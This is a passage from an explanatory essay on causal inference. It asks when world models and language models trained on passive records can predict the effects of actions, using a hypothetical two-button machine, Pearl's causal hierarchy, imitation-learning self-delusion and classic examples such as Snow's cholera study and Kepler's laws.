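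The training method can add to the problem. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) concerns models that predict an abstract description of the next observation, the kind of system LeCun favours. During training, a second network computes the correct description from a recording that already shows the action's effect. According to the paper, the predictor can sometimes match this description without using the action it receives as input. *ActSWM* (2026) similarly warns that a model given actions as input may still make the same predictions for different actions. It proposes checking whether predictions for different action sequences stay distinct over several steps, and whether one can recover the action from the change between successive internal states.

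Some models do respond to the actions they are given. *Magic-W0* (2026) reports that all three outputs of its robot model, including its predictions of motion, changed when the actions were replaced and the images, instructions and body readings were kept fixed. The changes were smaller when the action input contained more noise, as one would expect if the model was using the action. This shows that the model responds to actions, but showing that it responds correctly would require a comparison like that of Gaggar and colleagues.

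### Acting without experimenting

Acting on the world doesn't necessarily solve these problems, because an agent pursuing a reward may never try the actions it is wrong about. Suppose the operator of the two-button machine earns a point whenever the lamp lights, and believes that Hold always leaves it dark. She therefore presses only Reset, and averages half a point a press. Her predictions are as good as they could be, and she never sees anything that contradicts her belief about Hold.

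She could do much better if she knew how the machine worked. She would press Reset until the lamp lit, then press Hold for as long as $d$ stayed above zero, and go back to Reset if $d$ fell to zero or below. Each Reset would have a 40% chance of starting a run of Holds that never ended, so she would eventually settle on a bit of 1 and average 0.9 points a press.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analysed the equivalent situation in games with several players in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium, but may be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. For example, a firm that wrongly expects a price war might stay out of a market and so never discover its mistake.

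A little doubt could be enough to get the operator to try Hold. If she thought there was an even chance that Hold worked as it really does, she would risk very little by trying it and might gain 0.4 points a press for as long as she kept playing. Someone with those beliefs who reasoned perfectly about the value of information would try it, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even perfect reasoning does not guarantee this for every set of starting beliefs.

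Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable world, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions correctly, but in general not those of actions it does not take. To show how bad this can be, they choose an arbitrary computable policy and imagine a feared world. This world behaves exactly as the agent's ordinary beliefs predict as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it.

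They then give the agent a "dogmatic prior", in which the feared world has weight $1/2$ and the ordinary beliefs have weight $\varepsilon/2$, for some small number $\varepsilon$. The probability of the feared world is therefore $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

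from departing. It will stick to the policy whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the policy is always to press Reset, an operator with this prior is 91% sure that if she pressed Hold, she would never earn another point. She values Hold at no more than 0.09 points a press and Reset at about 0.5. The feared world and her ordinary beliefs give the same probability to every reading she sees, so after a million presses of Reset she is still 91% sure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a more general version, in which every possible world is paired with its own feared world.

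The result shows that an agent learning from its own rewarded behaviour has no general guarantee of learning about other behaviour. The prior is contrived, so the result does not show that ordinary agents are likely to get stuck in this way. The important difference from the operator's simpler mistake is that the feared harm is permanent, so even one trial seems too risky. Leike and Hutter mention several remedies from earlier work: adding a separate component that makes the agent explore, designing the agent to seek knowledge for its own sake, and making it optimistic about what it has not tried. All of them lead the agent to do some things mainly to find out what happens.

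### When untried actions do not matter

Someone who only wants to forecast can reply that none of this matters. The observer of the Reset-only operator has the lowest possible log loss and will keep it as long as the operator presses only Reset. Whether Hold keeps the bit doesn't affect those forecasts.

The reply is correct if the actor takes only actions that the record covers, in situations where the record covers them, and if nobody uses the forecasts to choose an action that affects the outputs. A tide table meets both conditions. People may change their plans after reading it, but their plans don't affect the tides. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of models that generate video. They accept image quality and plausibility as standards when the purpose is only to produce plausible video, but a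 model used for planning has to predict what would happen under alternative actions. Unless someone actively tries those actions, a learner needs a record that covers them.

The conditions can fail without any change in the world's rules. A new operator who likes to press Hold might take over the machine, or the present operator might ask the observer which button is more likely to light the lamp. The observer's perfect record doesn't help answer that question, because every prediction in it was about Reset. A language model trained only to continue text can face the same problem once people start asking it what they should do. Many of its answers will concern actions that people often take and write about, which the training text may cover well. The forecaster's reply gives no reason to trust the model's answers about other actions.

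When a model learns about robots from videos of people, another system has to infer the actions from the images because nobody recorded them. Yu and colleagues point out that a claim about what an action would do then also depends on that system, and that its errors can make it impossible to determine the effects of actions from the videos.

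## What a passive observer gets wrong when the actor knows more

Better coverage solves the problem of actions missing from the record, but even a record that contains every action many times can mislead an observer if the actor chose actions based on something the observer doesn't know.

### An operator who can see the bit

Suppose the operator of the two-button machine can see the hidden bit and wants the lamp lit. She presses Hold whenever the bit is 1 and Reset whenever it is 0. A fair coin sets the bit at the start, so her first press is equally likely to be Hold or Reset. If she presses Hold, the bit is 1 and stays 1, so the lamp lights with probability 0.9. If she presses Reset, the machine tosses a coin for a new bit, and the lamp lights with probability 0.5.

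Someone who presses Hold without seeing the bit gets a different result. The bit is 1 only half the time, so the lamp lights with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. At the first press, then,

$$P(\text{lit} \mid \text{Hold}) = 0.9 \quad \text{but} \quad P(\text{lit} \mid do(\text{Hold})) = 0.5.$$

As before, $do(\text{Hold})$ marks an action that somebody sets from outside. The bit is a confounder because it affects both the operator's choice of button and the lamp.

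A passive observer who assigns probability 0.9 to a lit lamp after Hold makes the best possible forecasts as long as this operator stays. If an operator who can't see the bit takes over, the same forecast has an average log loss of 1.74 bits when her first press is Hold, compared with 1 bit for always answering 1/2. The observer would also give the new operator bad advice, since Hold looks much better than Reset in the record but is no better for her first press.

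A longer record would not help, because a different world could have produced it. In this second world, Hold sets the bit to 1 instead of preserving it, and the operator can't see the bit. She tosses a coin to choose her first button. After a Reset, she presses Hold with probability 0.9 if the lamp was lit and 0.1 if it was dark. After her first Hold, she presses only Hold. Every possible record, however long, has the same probability in both worlds. But if someone presses Hold at the start without seeing the bit, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 in the second world and 0.5 in the first.

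The operator chose Reset at half of the first presses, and the record contains no evidence of what Hold would have done on those occasions. In 45% of all first presses, the operator chose Hold and the lamp was then lit, so the probability of a lit lamp under $do(\text{Hold})$ could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. If the observer also knows that the lamp is wrong one time in ten, the range narrows to 0.5 to 0.9, and the two worlds just described lie at its ends. More data of the same kind would give more precise estimates of these ends but would not narrow the range between them.

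A few random presses were enough to fix poor coverage, but they help much less here. If the informed operator let a coin choose the button in a tenth of cases, the frequency of a lit lamp after a first Hold would fall only from 0.9 to 0.86. The observer would also have to know which presses the coin decided.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, link to the activities of seeing, doing and imagining. Asking what a symptom tells us about a disease is a question about seeing. Asking whether an aspirin would cure a headache is about doing. If someone took the aspirin and the headache went away, asking whether it would have gone anyway is about imagining. In the two-button machine, the three levels give three different answers about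 the first press:

| Level | Question | Probability of a lit lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The informed operator pressed Hold. Did the lamp light? | 0.9 |
| Doing | Someone who can't see the bit presses Hold. Will the lamp light? | 0.5 |
| Imagining | The informed operator pressed Reset and the lamp was dark. Would it have lit if she had pressed Hold? | 0.1 |

The last answer is low because she pressed Reset only if the bit was 0. Hold would have kept the bit at 0, so the lamp would have lit only through an error.

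Bareinboim and colleagues define the levels with a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and from chance factors outside the model. For a question about seeing, one keeps the equations unchanged and looks only at the cases that match the observation. For a question about doing, one replaces only the chosen variable's equation with a constant. Imagining combines the two by using what actually happened to work out the probable values of the chance factors, then running the altered equations with those values.

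In their example, someone rolls two dice and an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference must be 0. But if someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability only 1/6, because the report doesn't affect the dice.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives a medical example in which observing who survives after taking a drug suggests the opposite of the drug's actual effect. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. If they take the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with that symptom and 10% of those without it.

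In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But if everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because 74% of the people who receive it are resistant. The model also implies that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment could check that figure directly, since nobody can go back and treat those patients.

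### Causes that run in either direction

Confounding is one reason why a table of observations may not reveal what an action does. Another is that the table may not show which of two things causes the other. Suppose that two lamps, A and B, are each lit half the time and match 80% of the time:

| | B lit | B dark |
|---|---|---|
| **A lit** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **A dark** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In one circuit, a coin toss sets A, and B copies A with probability 0.8. In another, the roles of A and B are reversed. Both circuits produce exactly this table, but if someone lights A by hand, B will be lit with probability 0.8 in the first circuit and 0.5 in the second. In a third circuit, neither lamp affects the other. Each copies the same hidden coin with probability 0.887, which again gives this table, and lighting either lamp by hand leaves the other's probability of being lit at 0.5.

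The same ambiguity arises more generally in causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Two diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. An independence means that once you know certain variables, learning another doesn't help you predict a third. Tadepalli, Barrie and Russell (2019) point out in *Learning Causal Trees with Latent Variables via Controlled Experimentation* that observational data alone cannot identify which of a class of equivalent diagrams is the true one.

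For three variables, the diagrams $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$ are all equivalent. In each, A and C are related, but knowing A doesn't help us predict C once we know B. The diagram $A \to B \leftarrow C$ is different, because A and C are independent until we learn B. (If either a burglar or a cat can set off an alarm, finding the cat makes a burglar less likely, but only for someone who has heard the alarm.) In 1990 Thomas Verma and Pearl proved the general rule for diagrams without hidden variables. Two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet. These meeting points sometimes let us infer the direction of causation from passive data, but they require at least three variables.

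### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural causal models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one in a given model if every model with the same lower-level probabilities also has the same higher-level ones. For example, doing would collapse to seeing if complete observational data determined the answer to every question about interventions. According to the theorem, the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero or, in the abstract's words, the levels "almost always separate".

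"Almost always" here means that the models in which a collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. A model can be written as the list of probabilities it gives to statements at the highest level, which makes it a point in a finite-dimensional space. A set of points in that space has measure zero if it has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If someone chose a model at random from any smooth probability distribution over the space, the chance of a collapse would be zero. The theorem doesn't establish how often scientists will meet the exceptions, because nobody chooses the world's mechanisms this way.

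A switch that always lights a lamp when it is on, and never when it is off, is an exception, because experiments with it settle every question about what the lamp would have done. Experiments no longer settle every such question if the lamp sometimes fails at random when the switch is on and sometimes lights at random when it is off. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions when there are two variables. In the first-press record, before using any knowledge about the lamp, the range left open for $do(\text{Hold})$ was as wide as the share of Resets, and the range for $do(\text{Reset})$ was as wide as the share of Holds. The two widths add up to 1, so observation always leaves at least one range open.

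The theorem concerns what follows from data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues say that no amount of data or computing time can make up for the missing information, and cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes-in, no causes-out". They also show that data can answer many causal questions when combined with partial knowledge of the causal diagram. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. For instance, if a coin decided every press, an observer can learn the effect of Hold from the record, but only by finding out about the coin from somewhere other than the table of buttons and lamp readings.

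Pearl (2018) goes further and lists seven tasks that he thinks systems cannot do if they learn only associations. The theorem supports this for a learner that has only observational data, but not for one whose training data include accounts of experiments or statements about what causes what.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

A predictor of an expert's record can act by sampling each action from its predictions of what the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can produce "self-delusion", in which the system treats its own action as evidence about the hidden state.

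In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from a record of these choices. As a passive predictor, the model correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses, and then correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

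Now let the model choose a box itself. It picks one at random, because it has no information about where the prize is. But in the record, opening box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1. If the model conditions on its own choice in the same way, it becomes certain of a prize whichever box it picks. Let $\theta$ be the position of the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ what it contains. The mistaken prediction is

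$$P(o = \text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

because $P(\theta \mid a)$ puts all the probability on the chosen box.

The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. A choice made without knowing $\theta$ says nothing about $\theta$, so the original probabilities stay in place:

$$P(o = \text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \frac12.$$

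The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. But applying the remedy requires knowing the direction of causation. If somebody put the prize into whichever box the player had chosen, the confident prediction would be right, yet the record of the expert's choices would look the same.

In the two-button machine, self-delusion can last forever. A network trained on the informed operator's record would learn that once she starts pressing Hold, she never stops. It would press Hold first in half of its own runs, and in half of those the bit would be 0, so the lamp would be dark nine times in ten. The network would keep pressing Hold anyway, because the operator did so after each dark reading, which she knew was an error. It would also keep predicting a lit lamp with probability 0.9, with an average log loss of 3.0 bits a press. About a third of all its runs, including those that begin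 with Reset, would end up this way.

An imitator that treated its own presses as interventions would update its belief $b$ only from the lamp and would press Hold with probability $b$. After one Hold and one dark reading, $b$ would be 0.1, so it would press Reset nine times in ten.

Ortega and colleagues also tested the remedy on a choice among five slot machine arms. The best arm paid with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert in their model chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator treats its own choices as evidence, choosing an arm raises the odds that it, rather than any given other arm, is the best by a factor of 6. A failure to pay lowers those odds by a factor of only 3, so the odds in the arm's favor double each time the imitator chooses it and it fails to pay.

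In one of three runs of this kind, the imitator chose the same inferior arm 19 times out of 20, though that arm gave a reward only five times. In another run it also settled mostly on an inferior arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often each method fails, but the odds explain why the failures occur.

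A network could learn the correct behaviour if an expert were available during training. The network would act, and the expert would then say what they would have done. Training would penalise the network more heavily the lower the probability it had given to the expert's action, but the network's own action would go into the history. Since the network would choose its actions without the expert's information, it would learn not to treat them as evidence of what the expert knew.

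A fixed record does not allow this. Once the network's action differs from the expert's, the rest of the recorded run no longer shows what would happen next. Another run that begins with the network's action may have had a different hidden state. Ortega and colleagues stressed that the difficulty would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence, because the expert's knowledge would still have affected which sequences were common. They considered learning from demonstrations alone, without assumptions about the confounder, an open problem.

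### Language models and robots

Language models may be prone to self-delusion because they learn from text by people who often knew things that the text didn't state. If a restaurant employee writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the sentence is good evidence that they are. A model that has only learned to continue human text may treat its own guess that cheeseburgers are on the menu as if an employee had written it, even though the guess is no evidence. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to its original claim about cheeseburgers after the customer corrects it.

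It is unclear how strongly current language models treat their own guesses as evidence. The argument applies most directly to a model trained only on text written by others. Developers now also train models on the models' own outputs, scored by people or automatic checks, which could teach them to give their own guesses less weight. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect should be small if the rest of the conversation reveals the relevant facts. Researchers could test for the effect directly by giving a model the same unsupported statement twice, once as its own guess and once as a report from an informed person, and comparing how much its later predictions change.

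Research on machines that imitate people also covers hidden influences, mostly in control tasks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) connects self-delusion with a known fault in systems that learn to drive from recordings. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so in the data it predicts that the driver will continue to brake. A hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, so the paper treats the hazard as the hidden confounder. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) gives other examples, such as a driver's tiredness, which affects both speed and steering, and a steady wind, which affects both the position and the heading of a small drone. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the demonstrations as following the ordinary probabilities of the expert's behaviour, and the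 imitator as acting under an intervention that replaces the expert's policy with its own.

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, trained world models on demonstrations from groups of simulated expert agents that had to coordinate. The agents' intentions influenced their actions but were not recorded. Ghosh replaced some of these actions with random ones. As the share of random actions grew, the models recovered the causes of events more accurately, and their errors under unfamiliar policies fell, by up to a factor of a hundred when the new policy was adversarial.

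Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal diagrams also predicted better, but this relationship disappeared when Ghosh compared models trained with the same share of random actions. A model without any diagram did as well on the same data, so the random actions seem to have mattered more than the diagrams. The experiment is a less clear test of confounding, because in Ghosh's equations the intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions. For a model that sees the full state and everyone's actions, the random actions may have helped mainly by improving the data's coverage of states and actions.

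Evidence about larger systems is limited partly because researchers rarely collect it. Yu and colleagues surveyed how recent papers evaluate generative world models and found that few tested alternative actions, even among those that claimed the models were useful for decisions.

### An error that observational accuracy cannot remove

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper prepared for a conference in May 2027, prove a lower bound on the error of a predictor that has learned the observational probabilities perfectly. They measure error by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Let $f(a)$ be the average outcome on record after action $a$, and $m(a)$ the average outcome when someone imposes $a$. If $o$ is the outcome under the intervention, then

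$$E\big[(o - f(a))^2\big] = E\big[(o - m(a))^2\big] + \big(m(a) - f(a)\big)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the unavoidable error due to chance. The second is the penalty for using the wrong average, and the total error cannot be less than this penalty. For a blind first press of Hold, with a lit lamp counting as 1 and a dark one as 0, $f$ is 0.9 and $m$ is 0.5. The total error is 0.41, of which 0.25 is unavoidable and 0.16 comes from relying on the record. More observational data would bring a learner's estimate closer to 0.9 rather than to the correct value, 0.5.

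The proof is a standard decomposition of squared error, and it gives a positive bound only where the two averages differ. It shows exactly what error remains even when a model predicts observational data perfectly. In a simulated world, Song and Cai increased the strength of the confounding from zero to one. The observational model's error rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while a causal model's error stayed near 0.040. The difference was smaller when the observed action revealed more about the hidden confounder. The causal model was given the true causal structure, so the test shows how much knowing that structure helped, but not that a learner could acquire it.

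Their tests with language model agents are harder to interpret. On 134 simulated household tasks, the full version of their causal method succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an agent whose world model learned from sequences of events. But the success rate was only 42.5% for an agent with the true causal structure and 41.8% for one with no world model. On another benchmark, an agent's success rate rose from 45% to 75% when Song and Cai highlighted its current goal without changing its causal diagram. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from how the method presented information to the agent.

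### Predictors that have also seen experiments

A defender of passive prediction can reply that experimenters are part of the world too. Trial reports, laboratory notebooks and repair manuals describe what happened when somebody intervened. A perfect predictor of everything, including experimenters, would have to predict the results of their experiments, so it would have the causal answers.

A passive predictor can learn the effects of actions from experiments that people have carried out and described. Suppose the record of the two-button machine included operators who chose the button by coin flip and noted this before each press. A perfect predictor would give a lit lamp a probability of 0.5 after a Hold chosen by coin flip and 0.9 after the informed operator's first Hold. The first prediction gives the effect of Hold, but anyone looking for that effect would have to know to specify the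 coin flip. If they mentioned only the button, the predictor would average over all the reasons people had for pressing it.

The reply also relies on somebody else to run the experiment instead of the learner. If no one has ever pressed Hold without seeing the bit, the record can't show whether the machine preserves the bit or sets it to 1. A predictor might guess by generalising from coin tosses in other experiments, and it could well be right. But it would be relying on an assumption about how this machine resembles the others, and if that assumption were wrong, its predictions of the record would be no less accurate.

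"Perfect" could also mean right about every action anyone might impose, after every possible history, as in the proof that prediction requires tracking hidden state. Such a predictor can, by definition, answer every question about doing. But achieving the lowest possible log loss on a passive record doesn't show that a predictor is perfect in this sense, because a predictor that gave 0.9 for a blind Hold and one that gave 0.5 could both achieve it. Even a perfect predictor of this kind could lack answers to questions about imagining, such as how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

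## When passive data does reveal the world's structure

The causal hierarchy theorem limits learners who have only observational data. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, accepts that further assumptions can make up for missing interventions. Defenders of passive learning can reply that learners usually know something besides their data. They may know what the actor could see, that some disturbance was accidental, or that the world's rules are probably simple. Such knowledge can let an observer reach conclusions that would otherwise require an experiment.

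### When the record contains everything the actor knew

Let $s$ be the hidden state after a history $h$, and let $P(o \mid s, a)$ be the probability of the output $o$ if the next action is $a$. An action that somebody sets from outside carries no information about $s$, so

$$P(o \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid h).$$

An observer who finds $a$ in the record has to allow for what the actor's choice reveals:

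$$P(o \mid h, a) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid h, a), \qquad P(s \mid h, a) = P(s \mid h)\, \frac{P(a \mid h, s)}{P(a \mid h)}.$$

If the actor used only the history, plus perhaps a coin toss unrelated to $s$, then $P(a \mid h, s) = P(a \mid h)$ and the fraction equals 1. In that case

$$P(o \mid h, a) = P(o \mid h, do(a)),$$

and the observer can read the effect of an action straight from the record. The actor must also have taken $a$ some of the time after $h$, since otherwise the left side is undefined.

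The operator of the two-button machine who can see the bit breaks the first condition. She always starts with Hold when the bit is 1, but only half the time overall, so the fraction is 2 and raises the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 1. Recording the bit would not be enough to correct this, because she never presses Hold when the bit is 0. If she occasionally did so by mistake and the bit were recorded, an observer could measure how often the lamp lights after Hold for each value of the bit and average the two frequencies: $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, the correct probability for a blind press.

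Sequences of actions need more care. Suppose an operator who cannot see the bit starts with Hold. If the lamp lights she presses Hold again nine times in ten, and if it stays dark she presses Reset nine times in ten. Among recorded runs that begin with two Holds, the second reading is lit 75.6% of the time, because most of those runs had a lit first reading. But if someone decided in advance to press Hold twice, the second reading would be lit only half the time. The observer gets this right by predicting one step at a time and averaging over the first reading, $0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.5$. For $T$ actions the rule is

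$$P(o_T \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_T)) = \sum_{o_1, \dots, o_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t).$$

This is the sequential back-door formula. In Pearl's terminology, a back-door path is a connection between an action and its outcome that runs through the causes of the action. Here the recorded history blocks every such path. The formula contains only next-output probabilities, so under these conditions we can predict the effects of interventions by running an ordinary predictor forward with the actions fixed.

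Ghosh extends the formula to several actors by averaging over what the others would do, given the history. Suppose a table rises only if Ann and Ben both lift it. Each lifts half the time, and they always lift together because they coordinate with a nod that isn't recorded. In the record, the table rises whenever Ann lifts, but if somebody told her to lift regardless of the nod, it would rise half the time. The formula gives this answer if the record includes occasions when Ann lifted alone. When the two coordinate perfectly, there are no such occasions, which is why Ghosh needed random actions in the demonstrations.

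According to Yu and colleagues, the conditions hold in fully instrumented simulators and for many tabletop robots, where the log contains everything the controller used. They think such cases are less common than recent papers suggest. An observer also can't confirm from the record alone that it is complete, because a blind operator on a different machine could have produced the same record as the informed operator.

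### Accidents and changing circumstances

Sometimes the action varies by accident, for reasons unconnected with the hidden state. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared the customers of two water companies, one of which had moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. The companies' pipes ran along the same streets, and neighbours often had different suppliers for reasons unconnected with their health, so the supplier varied roughly as it would have in a randomised experiment. Snow counted 37 deaths for every 10,000 houses supplied by the company that had moved its intake, and 315 for every 10,000 supplied by the other.

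Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. It has to affect the action, have no connection with the confounder, and affect the outcome only through the action. Suppose that Reset jams on damp days, so that the informed operator has to start with Hold whatever the bit is:

| Weather | First presses that are Reset | First readings that are lit |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50% | 70% |
| Damp | 0% | 50% |

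On damp days the first press is always Hold, and the weather is independent of the coin that set the bit. The observer can therefore conclude, without ever seeing the bit, that the probability of a lit lamp after a blind Hold is 0.5.

We can learn less about Reset from the same record. The usual estimate divides the change in the outcome by the change in the action. Dry weather makes a lit lamp 20 points more common and Reset 50 points more common, which gives an effect of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. This is the correct effect of pressing Reset instead of Hold when the bit is 0, where the probability of a lit lamp rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The average effect over all first presses is zero. The estimate differs because the operator presses Hold in any weather when the bit is 1, so the instrument provides no evidence about Reset in those cases.

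An observer can sometimes learn from a change in circumstances without knowing what changed. In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method that uses records from several environments, such as different hospitals or years. It assumes that a variable responds to its direct causes in the same way in every environment, unless something has altered the variable's own mechanism.

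The two lamps that match 80% of the time, whose table fits three different circuits, show how this works. Suppose the frequencies change from one day to the next:

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A is lit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B is lit | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B is lit, given that A is lit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B is lit, given that A is dark | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A is lit, given that B is lit | 0.80 | 0.97 |
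| A is lit, given that B is dark | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The chance that B is lit, given A's state, is the same on both days, but the chance that A is lit, given B's state, is different. If A controls B, replacing the fair coin that sets A with one that comes up lit 90% of the time is enough to explain the change. If B controls A, both B's coin and A's response to B must have changed, in amounts that happened to leave B's chances given A the same. No single change to the hidden-coin circuit would produce the second column either. An observer who believes that only one part changed can therefore infer that A controls B.

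With more variables, the method tries every set of possible predictors and keeps those that predict the target the same way in every environment. It reports only the variables found in every set it kept. With high probability these are all direct causes, provided no environment altered the target's own mechanism and no hidden variable confounds the result. The method is conservative, and it reports nothing if the environments differ too little.

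### The shape of the noise

Under some assumptions, a single table of data on two variables is enough to show which one causes the other. Shohei Shimizu and his co-authors introduced one such method in 2006, called LiNGAM ("linear non-Gaussian acyclic model"). It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise, that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, and that the noise does not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

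Suppose two fair coin flips set $X$ and $E$ each to $+1$ or $-1$, and $Y = X + E$. For an observer who sees only $X$ and $Y$, the best straight line for predicting $Y$ from $X$ is $Y = X$. The error is $Y - X = E$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability whatever $X$ is, as expected if $X$ causes $Y$ and the noise is independent of $X$.

The best line in the other direction is $X = Y/2$, and its error is $X - Y/2$:

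| $Y$ | Probability | $X - Y/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | −1 or +1, equally likely |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The error averages zero at every value of $Y$, so it is uncorrelated with $Y$. But its spread depends on $Y$. The error is always 0 when $Y$ is 2 or −2, and always has size 1 when $Y$ is 0. If $Y$ caused $X$ as LiNGAM assumes, the error would not depend on $Y$, so the observer can reject that direction.

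This fails if $X$ and $E$ are Gaussian with equal variance. The error in the reverse direction is then $(X - E)/2$, which is uncorrelated with $X + E$. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so both directions fit perfectly. A 1950s theorem by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich implies that, in linear models with two variables, the direction is unidentifiable only in the Gaussian case. Nearly Gaussian noise is a problem in practice, because the observer needs a great deal of data to detect the difference.

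The inference also depends on ruling out other machines that could produce the same record. For example, a device could choose $Y$ first, with the probabilities in the table, then set $X$ to $Y/2$ if $Y$ is not 0 and toss a coin for $X$ if it is. An intervention would distinguish this device from the original. If somebody set $Y$ to 2, $X$ would always be 1 in this device, whereas in the original it would still be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. LiNGAM excludes this device because it assumes that noise is independent of the input, and here the coin is tossed only when $Y$ is 0.

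### Hidden state from repeated readings, and the case of the planets

In a deterministic world, an observer may be able to recover a hidden state from repeated readings of one quantity. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed. One photograph shows only the angle, but two in quick succession also show the speed. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that if the state has $m$ dimensions, $2m + 1$ successive readings of a single quantity almost always determine it, so five are enough for the pendulum. The readings give a smooth one-to-one copy of the set of possible states, though in different coordinates.

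The theorem assumes that the state stays within a bounded region and changes smoothly, without randomness, and that the readings contain no errors. "Almost always" means that a tiny change to the system or the measurement would remove any exception. For example, photographs taken exactly once per swing all show the same angle, but changing the interval slightly would fix this. The two-button machine does not meet these assumptions because its lamp makes random errors.

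Takens's theorem is about what a system does when left alone. To say what would happen if somebody disturbed it, an observer needs laws, and planetary astronomy is the best historical example of finding laws by observation. Johannes Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions, and found that the square of a planet's period $T$ is proportional to the cube of its distance $r$ from the Sun. A body that moves steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. If $T^2 = c\,r^3$, the acceleration is

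$$\frac{4\pi^2 r}{c\,r^3} = \frac{4\pi^2}{c} \cdot \frac{1}{r^2},$$

which is the inverse-square law that Isaac Newton published in 1687, here for circular orbits. Saturn is about 25 times as far from the Sun as Mercury, so nature had already supplied the variation in distance that an experimenter would have wanted.

Newton connected this law with falling objects on Earth. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so its acceleration should be 1/3,600 of the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, or 0.0027. The Moon's distance and period give the same figure. The resulting theory correctly predicted the results of actions nobody had yet taken, such as launching a satellite.

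Astronomy was an unusually easy case. The planets' positions are visible, their motion involves almost no randomness, and nobody steers them using information the astronomer lacks. Even so, Newton also ran experiments, swinging pendulums filled with different materials to check that weight is proportional to mass. The orbits alone reveal only the product of the Sun's mass and the gravitational constant. Separating the two took Henry Cavendish's measurement of the attraction between lead balls, published in 1798.

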